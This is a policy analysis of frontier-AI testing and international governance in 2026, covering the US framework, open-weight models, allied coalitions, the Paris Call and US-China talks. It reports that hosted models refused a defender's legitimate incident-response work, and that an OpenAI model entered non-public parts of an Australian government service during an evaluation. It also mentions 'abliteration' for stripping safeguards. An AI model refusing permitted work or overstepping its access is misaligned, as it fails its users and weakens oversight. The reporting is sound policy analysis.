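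Hugging Face started with leading commercial models. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

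The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Within hours, the team had used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Because the model ran locally, neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. Equal treatment would allow that as long as the model passed its tests. It would conflict with defenders' needs only if a model failed because it was too good at hacking, since they may want to use that model. The industry letter argues that defenders need abilities comparable to those of their attackers.

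Closed developers could meet part of this need by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. The executive order's trusted partners are supposed to get early access for a similar purpose. But a company left off the list would not have this version in an emergency, and a defender using a hosted model would still have to send its logs to someone else. Access is also uneven for researchers. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers make special arrangements for people who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get access.

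The models that carried out the attack were closed, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and an internal prototype. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, which supports the letter's claim that closed models are not automatically safe. In Hall's article, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, draws the broader conclusion that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, such as the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox it runs in. Testing the weights alone would miss some of this for closed models too, although their developers at least control the service they sell.

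The case for open models is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because defenders can patch software much faster than anyone can make a vaccine. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that getting written information is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. An attacker also needs laboratory skills, equipment and materials, and has to get past companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Closed models can also supply much of the same information. Human uplift studies could show how far this holds for a given model, but somebody has to run them before its developer publishes the weights.

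### Open weights in return for an antitrust safe harbour

Leaving American open models untested does not ensure that companies will build good ones. In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a way to encourage such models in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. They argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and unpredictable. Price matters too. Any cloud company can host an open model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

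Their proposal uses something that the closed labs want, a safe harbour that would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security. The labs have asked Congress for one because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and their lawyers are unsure how much contact it allows. According to another essay in Just Security, the lawyers might not let a researcher contact a counterpart at a rival company even about a security problem.

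Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant the safe harbour on the condition that a lab release capable open-weight versions of its models on a regular schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The scheme is voluntary, like the August framework, but it would test the open models that the framework leaves out. It therefore answers the safety objection better than a plain exemption would.

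Labs might still refuse. They keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, and publishing the weights would help rivals far more than a paid account does. The safe harbour also doesn't affect developers that don't need it, including all Chinese developers.

### How voluntary the framework is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said such reviews should not become standard practice in the long run, according to RANE (2026). The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July.

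Adam Conner concludes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". After what happened to Anthropic, other companies know what might happen to them if they refuse. Conner criticizes the administration from the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

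Defenders of the framework can correctly reply that export controls come from a separate law, which the government could use with or without the framework. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company deciding whether to cooperate will care more about the threat of export controls than about which law authorizes them. So the access the government gets from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is poor evidence of what goodwill alone can achieve.

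Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said in TechCentral.ie that a closed-only framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of developers, while the country still lacks a predictable process set by law. Conner wants Congress to create such a process, which could let the government restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. The same protections would apply if a government restricted an open-weight model.

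Secrecy makes the problem worse. The administration's defenders justify it by citing national security and a framework that is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Conner worries that a president could use an unpublished process to reward friends, for instance by giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

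The framework's secrecy limits what it can contribute to an international agreement. Other governments cannot easily accept American test results in place of their own when the threshold is classified and the rules are hidden. They might instead hope for early access as trusted partners, but it is unclear whether they qualify. The European Union declined to comment on this and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

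### The advantage to Chinese developers

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models". He thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the framework might help Chinese open-source developers, which the administration probably did not intend.

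Anthropic may have to wait a month or more to sell a finished model, while Moonshot can sell one on the day it is ready. How much the delay matters depends on how close the Chinese models are to the American ones.

Supporters of the exclusion reply that American open-weight developers get the same freedom, and Brookings has published the argument that people around the world will adopt American open models if they are as good as the Chinese ones. They also argue that no voluntary framework would have delayed Moonshot, so including open models would only have put more American companies at a disadvantage.

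The first reply is a reasonable bet on competition, but if publishing the weights lets an American company skip the review, the framework rewards the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Few companies would publish the weights of their best model just to save a month, but one that was already undecided about doing so might. The second reply is right about voluntary testing, but it is also a reason to prefer a compulsory rule, which would make Moonshot wait as well.

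### Kimi K3 outside the framework

The framework came too late for K3, but it would have made little difference even if it had existed in June. From 16 to 26 July, K3 was a closed model ranked just behind the best American ones, so it might have met the reported definition of a covered model. Moonshot could then have offered it to the US government up to 30 days before sharing it with partners, but the company would have had no obvious reason to, and the framework would not have penalized it for declining.

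The exclusion of open models would have applied once the weights were released on 27 July. In August, US officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to testing under the framework, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. CAISI can still test such models on its own initiative, as it did when it assessed K3's cyber abilities with UK AISI. But if it found something alarming, the framework would give the government no way to act on it.

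Any limit on K3 would have to come from other laws, such as export controls or procurement rules. Hoefer called restrictions on Chinese models "an access and procurement fight" that the administration was still negotiating separately. Even the expansion WIRED reported would not have changed this, because Moonshot would still have had to volunteer.

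## The case for an agreement among allied states

The American framework neither rewards a company like Moonshot for volunteering nor penalizes it for staying away. Supporters of an allied agreement think a group of willing states could change that. The members would first agree on testing, then share things that other countries want, such as advanced chips and early access to models, and withhold them from states that stayed outside.

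### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed a coalition of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a personal essay from June 2026. The member states would coordinate their testing rules. Amodei wants a qualified third party to test every model above a computation threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Compatible standards would spare companies from meeting different demands in each country, and regulators could learn from one another how to measure the risks. Police and intelligence agencies would also work together against misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons.

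Testing is a small part of the bargain. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would align how they approve new medicines, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and coordinate their response if AI destroyed jobs. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

Amodei wants the advantages of joining the coalition and the disadvantages of exclusion to grow steadily. The coalition would begin with democracies, then admit less like-minded countries willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If some governments never did, Amodei thinks the coalition would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

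A government with little interest in AI safety may still care a great deal about chips, so this package offers a much stronger incentive than an agreement about testing alone. But it also ties testing to a contest with China, so a government could accept every test and still refuse to join or be turned away by the members. Anthropic would also gain from the chip controls, since they slow its Chinese competitors.

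### Access for "trusted partners"

When G7 leaders met in France that month, they discussed the narrower idea of giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, citing Reuters). The summit ended on 17 June, five days after the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos, which showed allies how quickly Washington could cut off a model.

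It is unclear whether the partners would be states, companies or both, and whether they would have to do anything in return. If the United States gave access only to countries that tested models properly, access would be a reward for joining an evaluation agreement. Without such a condition, giving access would just be export policy. Testers also need much more than permission to use a model, including access to a version without safeguards.

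On the day the summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a global AI cooperation organisation that Beijing was setting up. Stan describes China as offering cheap or free models alongside the organisation. The offer weakens the allies' bargaining position, because access to an American model is worth less to a country that can download one nearly as good.

### Certifying states instead of companies

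Amodei does not explain who would decide whether a country's rules were good enough. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, had already worked out an answer. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would cover civilian AI and leave military systems to other agreements. Their plan has six steps:

1. States with leading labs set up regulators and help other states build similar ones.
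2. The IAIO and these regulators write minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
3. The IAIO checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Members allow an AI product into their markets only if every state in its supply chain has a certificate.
5. Members stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified states.
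6. In a stricter version, a state must adopt both trade limits to get its own certificate.

The sixth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules burdens the government that does it, so each government hopes another will. Under the stricter version, the penalty would already be in every member's law, and a government would have to take deliberate action to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues admit that this would make the agreement harder to launch. If a major market left, others might follow, and the agreement could revert to its weaker form or collapse.

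Under the proposal, a certified state might have to license the development of any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would also license the companies that train such models, as well as data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company would have to tell its regulator about the data, hardware and training method before training began, and data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

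A big advantage of having the IAIO certify states, rather than send international inspectors into companies, is that the United States and China wouldn't have to show each other their secrets. American regulators would monitor Anthropic, and Chinese regulators would monitor Moonshot. States without the staff to monitor their own companies could ask the IAIO to do it for them. But the scheme works only if states can rely on each other's regulators.

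Trager and colleagues wanted the organisation to become global. They also considered a "club" of aligned states, which could start sooner and would share sensitive information more easily, but they thought other countries would be less likely to see its rules as legitimate or follow them. Still, they recommended starting with a smaller group while wider talks continued. A working small agreement would give its members a fallback and might put pressure on other states.

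The 2023 proposal assumed that countries with leading labs would soon have domestic rules based on licensing or something similar. The European Union now has binding duties, but the United States has a voluntary framework whose founding order disclaims any licensing requirement. The United States, which has the most leading labs, might therefore fail to qualify. The allies could lower the standard to admit it, but they would then find it awkward to exclude China for having weak rules.

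The other difference is the strength of open-weight models. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods, and thought export controls would have to evolve. Anyone can download published weights, so there is no shipment to stop at a border. The supply-chain rule could also block American models. Thinking Machines used a Chinese Kimi model to generate early training data for Inkling, so if China had no certificate, members applying the rule strictly would have to keep Inkling off their markets.

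### An agency, a chips agreement and a shared project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) responded to the IAIO with a plan modelled on the regulation of nuclear power. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas the IAIO would certify states. Belfield called the difference a matter of degree, and expected the agency to grow gradually out of cooperation between the AI safety institutes.

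More intrusive monitoring makes it harder to protect companies' secrets. Belfield suggested that the agency could do most of its checks on companies' chip use remotely, with cryptographic methods that do not reveal what the chips are computing. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres and check a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. This could help detect a secret training run, but someone would still have to test the finished model to find out what it could do.

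Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A few allies could enforce this, because the key companies in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date so quickly that a country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive for long. Trager and colleagues had suggested a similar limit on exports, so the two plans differ more on inspection than on enforcement.

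Belfield conceded that a chip embargo encourages smuggling, domestic chipmaking and training methods that need less computation. The plan also assumes that computing power will remain the main source of progress, and Belfield said the case for the plan would be much weaker otherwise. Export controls on China began in October 2022. They may well have delayed K3, but less than four years later the Chinese company's model still came close to the best American ones.

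Belfield's most ambitious proposal was for the United States, its allies and leading companies to build frontier models together. It is based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contribute more get better access to the technology. Allies would own part of the project, so they would have a far stronger claim to test its models than a memorandum between institutes could give them. The arrangement would not cover models built outside it.

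### When one side has no leading labs

An agreement among allies still has to offer something to each of them. Suppose State A hosts five leading labs and State B hosts none, and a proposed agreement would let each state's institute test models from the other's labs before release. If each lab releases two major models a year, B's institute could test up to ten a year and A's would test none. The terms are the same for both states, but A has no reason to sign.

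B therefore has to pay with something other than models:

| What B could offer | Why A might want it | What A might grant |
|---|---|---|
| Market entry after a shared test | A's labs avoid repeating the test in B | Full test reports and early warning of dangerous findings |
| Test expertise, such as specialists in biology or hacking | A's institute can test more models, or test them better | A place in joint tests before release |
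| Speakers of languages that A's testers don't know | Safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages | Early access to a near-final version for those tests |
| Computing sites with plentiful electricity | A's labs need somewhere to put their data centres | Chip exports and computing time for B's institute |

Expertise is probably the best thing a small country can offer, because A cannot easily replace it. UK AISI helped test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release even though Anthropic is American. Access to B's market is worth less if B has five million people, but several small states could bargain as a bloc, as EU members do. Electricity is useful only while A's labs are short of it. Belfield thought Canada, France and Scandinavia could contribute cheap power to a joint project, and Britain and Canada could contribute skilled researchers.

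A also has to be able to deliver what it promises. Its government controls export licences and its own institute's reports, but may not control access to unreleased models. In a voluntary system, A can only ask its five labs to give B's testers access, so an agreement that promised B this access could fail if one lab refused. B would do better to get the labs to sign too, or to ask for things that A's government can provide by itself.

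A can stop sending test reports more easily than B can take back a data centre's electricity supply. If either side could leave on six months' notice, as in the memorandum between Australia and Canada, B might build a power station and lose its access soon afterwards. B should therefore ask for a commitment that lasts as long as its investment.

B might find it easier to join the IAIO. A country with no frontier companies has little to regulate, and the IAIO could monitor any that appeared. B would contribute mainly by closing its market to uncertified states. But this could be a major sacrifice for a country that relied on free Chinese models.

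### The Paris Call

Governments have not come close to adopting any of these plans. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, when French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers in person and by video.

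The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI.

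The signatories' promises come with a good deal of room for manoeuvre:

| Promise | Limit |
|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline |
| Publish the findings of evaluations in a standard format | Only findings that are not sensitive |
| Developers will support tests by independent evaluators | Where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
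| Developers will have ways to shut their models down | Only operations "within their control" |
| Share information about serious incidents | Signatories will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Only for concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The promise on shutdowns does not cover open-weight models after publication, but the text addresses them elsewhere. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration" (altering a model so that it stops refusing requests), and say it is important to reduce this danger while keeping the benefits of open weights. But they do not promise to test a model without its safeguards before publishing it.

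The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks teeth. The text supports this complaint, since it sets no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise.

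Supporters of an allied agreement expect countries to join for benefits that only members get. The Paris Call falls short as a first step towards such an agreement because it gives its signatories no chips, models or market access, and a country loses nothing by staying out. Its openness to new signatures helped it gain three states within a day, but those states committed to very little. Its most useful part may be the common format for test results, which would also help countries that never sign.

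### Whether outsiders could join later

 

Ryan (2026) objected to Amodei's plan the same month in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, arguing that managing a global risk takes verification and legitimacy, and that a closed group will struggle to achieve either. Inspectors have to see the places where the danger is, which may not be the places that members trust. Countries are also more likely to follow rules they helped write.

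Ryan is especially concerned about developing countries, which appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits. Many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, so a dangerous model could do them great harm. The point about verification applies most obviously to China, because a coalition that tested every American model would still have no right to see a Chinese one before release, though Ryan does not name a country or model whose absence would matter most.

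Amodei would reply that outsiders can join later, which is plausible for a country such as Kenya, already a member of the International Network, but much less so for China. His proposal requires members to reject AI-powered repression and defend one another against adversaries' AI, so China would have to change far more than its testing rules. The IAIO would be easier for China to join, at least in principle, because it would judge a state only on how it regulates AI.

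Belfield thought including China would make it harder for countries to undercut each other on safety, but expected hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to the chip controls and fears of spying to keep China out. Countries that joined late would also have to follow rules others had written, which is Ryan's complaint about legitimacy. Founders could reduce this problem by giving new members a say in revising the standards.

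### Kimi K3 from outside the group

Moonshot would have had no obligations to Amodei's coalition in July 2026, because China would not have been a member. The coalition's institutes could still have tested Moonshot's model K3 once it went on sale, as the British and American institutes did. Members could also have required K3 to pass the same tests before entering any of their markets. Moonshot would then have risked losing customers in America, Europe and Japan together, which is a stronger reason to cooperate than the risk of losing one market.

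Under the IAIO's rule, by contrast, members would have had to exclude K3 if China had no certificate, even if the model was perfectly safe. Moonshot would have gained nothing by submitting it for tests, since only the Chinese government could have fixed the problem. K3 almost certainly passed the suggested threshold, because by the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 50 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁴ operations after about 3.3 trillion tokens of training data.

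China would have had to license frontier training, as well as check chatbots' answers, to earn a certificate under the outlined standards. Chinese regulators would then have overseen K3 before its release, and other members would have had to trust their work. Belfield's chips agreement gives China a clearer reason to accept such oversight because it offers a way to regain access to advanced chips. But the US government would have to be willing to sell them to a country whose companies it accuses of theft.

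Members could not have recalled the weights after 27 July under any of these plans, even by ordering Hugging Face to remove its copy. Hugging Face has since signed the Paris Call, which sets no specific duty for platforms that host other developers' models.

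## The case for starting with the United States and China

An agreement among allies would have given nobody a say over Kimi K3 before its release. Some experts would therefore begin with the United States and China. Companies in these two countries build nearly all the leading models, so an agreement that left out either country would miss many of the most dangerous ones. Supporters also think a narrow agreement is achievable, because it needs only two signatures and both governments have reason to fear terrorists or criminals using a powerful model.

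Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that rivals have made such bargains before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. An accident would have threatened both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

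### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two governments signalled interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to set up a further dialogue, according to a June essay in The Wire China by Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist. American media had reported three AI topics for the summit, which neither side had officially confirmed: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by people outside governments. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

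On 23 July, ministers from the 21 members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, signed a statement in Chengdu that supported open-source AI with "strong security assurance" and called for respect for intellectual property. The United States and China both signed, a day after the White House accused Moonshot of theft. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) quotes Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, who thought the phrase "strong security assurance" offered a way forward for governments that were nervous about open models but keen to test and use them. The reported wording does not name any test, so a government could claim to provide this assurance with almost any check.

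American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade talks in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

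The two governments described the same agreement slightly differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November". China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and promised an exchange "in November". The difference in names may be only a matter of taste, but one side could later argue that an ordinary model is not superintelligent and so falls outside the talks.

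The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The most relevant promise for an evaluation agreement came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was an American expectation, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing before release.

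### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. The reports could both be true, because Trump was speaking about worldwide rules at the APEC leaders' meeting, and an agreement between two countries would not be one.

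The guardrails themselves are harder to identify. China's foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but described no specific safety mechanism. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should work together to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but this is an aim rather than an agreement to take specific steps.

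Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said the commitment covered "any military decisions", then said it covered only major military operations. The second version would leave many more decisions to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

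Trump and Xi apparently agreed on a principle for military AI but announced nothing about testing models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the November meeting "the next round", so the September talks apparently counted as the first. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November round. Officials may have held it in Shenzhen without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

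### Why open-weight models might come first

Loke and Casper think the United States and China should start with open-weight models, mainly because anyone can inspect them. An American tester can download a Chinese model and check it against an agreed standard without trusting the developer or the Chinese government, and a Chinese tester can do the same with an American model. Closed models would require much more trust, or special arrangements for access.

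Both governments also want open models to succeed. The US AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and China treats them as central to its industrial strategy. An attack using an open-weight model, which Loke and Casper call a "Chernobyl Moment" in The Wire China, could turn the public in both countries against all such models.

Neither country can deal with misuse alone, because the models cross borders easily. China blocks Hugging Face, but Chinese companies account for 41% of the models people download from it. A criminal in a third country could use either country's models to attack a hospital in the other. Bucknall and colleagues give a similar example outside AI, in which the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

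The essay proposes a technical working group instead of a treaty. Policy and technical experts from both countries would meet regularly, take advice from leading developers, and share their main concerns and best practices. If that went well, they could write common standards for high-risk open-weight models and eventually agree on limits for closed models too.

An agreement could build on work already done in both countries. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China urged developers of open models to strengthen their checks for security flaws, and a think tank linked to the government tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour.

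The argument about inspection is weaker than it looks, however, because it applies only after a developer has published the weights, too late to prevent the release. Open weights help the two countries compare methods and check each other's findings on models already in circulation, but they don't let an American tester examine the next Kimi model before it comes out.

A deal limited to open-weight models would also favor the United States. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the deal would limit China's strongest models and leave out the strongest American ones. China would probably want something in return, such as tests of American closed models.

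### China's debate over open releases

China's government has to weigh the dangers of open models against their benefits. Open models help Chinese factories and businesses adopt AI, and they reduce the effect of American chip controls. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, chaired the APEC meeting in Chengdu and presented the meeting's statement as the first by APEC ministers to secure cooperation on open-source AI.

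But the strongest Chinese models are approaching the level at which Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April. On 8 July, Shen (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks. Some analysts expected the authorities to respond. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thought China might decide that such models were "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

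This is a prediction by an outside researcher, and there is little public evidence that Beijing now shares that view. Less than three weeks later, Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule, and China's filing rules did not prevent it.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would take the dialogue beyond responding to accidents and bring it close to the subject that Bessent raised on 10 November. This overlap suggests that the idea has supporters on both sides, even if neither government has committed to it.

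### What rivals can safely share

Exchanging test methods could help a rival build a better model or expose a country's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues separate four dangers. Joint work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then consider how far these dangers apply to four kinds of safety work:

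| Kind of work | What the two sides could exchange | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification**: checking claims about a model or data centre | Ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a rival's chips or security systems |
| **Protocols**: agreed procedures | A common definition of an AI incident, or criteria for judging a developer's safety plan | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies |
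| **Infrastructure**: shared tools and computing power | Software for running tests | A partner uses the computing power to build something harmful |
| **Evaluations**: the tests themselves | Tests for false or biased answers, and research on making tests reliable | Testers reveal how to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could share verification and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not think rivals should avoid the latter two altogether.

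Elicitation, or bringing out a model's full ability, shows why evaluations are difficult. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. This helps testers measure the most a model can do, but developers also used it to improve their products, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in. An American tester who showed Chinese colleagues how to bring out K3's full hacking ability might therefore be teaching them how to make a better hacking model.

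A good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone develop that ability. Someone trying to build a model that helps make weapons could run the test after each change and keep the changes that raised the score. Cyber tests may also expose a country's defences, because testers sometimes need detailed knowledge of its networks to judge how much damage a model could do. If the two countries tested a model together, each would also have to give the other's staff access to systems that those staff could tamper with.

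A lot of evaluation work carries much less risk because it doesn't require anyone to reveal a dangerous question or the best way to get an answer. The two countries could study how to stop developers from training on test questions. They could work on testing models in many languages, where each would benefit from the other's speakers. They could also compare the systems that monitor AI models in use, or share general software for running tests, such as UK AISI's Inspect.

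Bessent's "best practices" could include procedures, which would be fairly safe to agree on, or biological test questions and elicitation methods, which would be much riskier to exchange. For procedures, the two governments could agree that developers should test a version without safeguards a certain number of weeks before release, and that some results should delay the release. But if the two countries share only procedures, neither will know how hard the other's tests are, and a model could pass in Beijing because the test was easy. Bucknall and colleagues mention audits whose results outsiders could verify, and early experiments with running tests while keeping the test data private. These might eventually reduce this problem.

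### Talks between competitors

Critics worry that one side would use the talks to get ahead, and both capitals have grounds for suspicion. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. The Commerce Department did tighten its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent, the American official most closely associated with the dialogue, told CNBC the day after the meeting that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

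Supporters reply that the two sides can choose subjects that reveal little. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, but also warned that distrust could hinder them. The Open Skies Treaty is a useful precedent. It let countries fly over one another's territory to look for signs of military activity, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance what the others could see.

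This is a good answer to fears about leaks, but a less convincing one to the danger that Loke and Casper raise, that a government might "weaponize safety standards". Suppose a Chinese institute found a serious flaw in K3 and told CAISI about it in confidence. US officials could then cite the flaw as a reason to ban Chinese models, and China would stop sharing what it found. The two sides could promise not to use shared findings this way, but that promise would be hard to keep if the flaw was serious, because US officials could reasonably insist on warning American users.

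### An alert channel without thresholds

Public statements about the incident channel do not establish who will staff it, which incidents count, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

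In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accidentally entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might well have taken it for American espionage, and a quick call from Washington could have mattered a great deal.

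Chinese commentators seem to recognise the problem. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists tasks for the next round of talks. The first is to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is to settle which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if they don't. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

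A channel only a few months old can therefore be expected to lack thresholds, and Bucknall and colleagues list a common definition of an AI incident among the easier things for rivals to agree on. Open-weight models raise a harder problem. Bessent described a channel through which each government would report serious incidents involving "its" models. This suits closed models, whose developers can see what customers do with them. But if someone in a third country downloaded K3 and used it to attack a power company, Moonshot and the Chinese government might not know. The channel would work better for open models if the country that discovered an incident also had to report it, whoever built the model.

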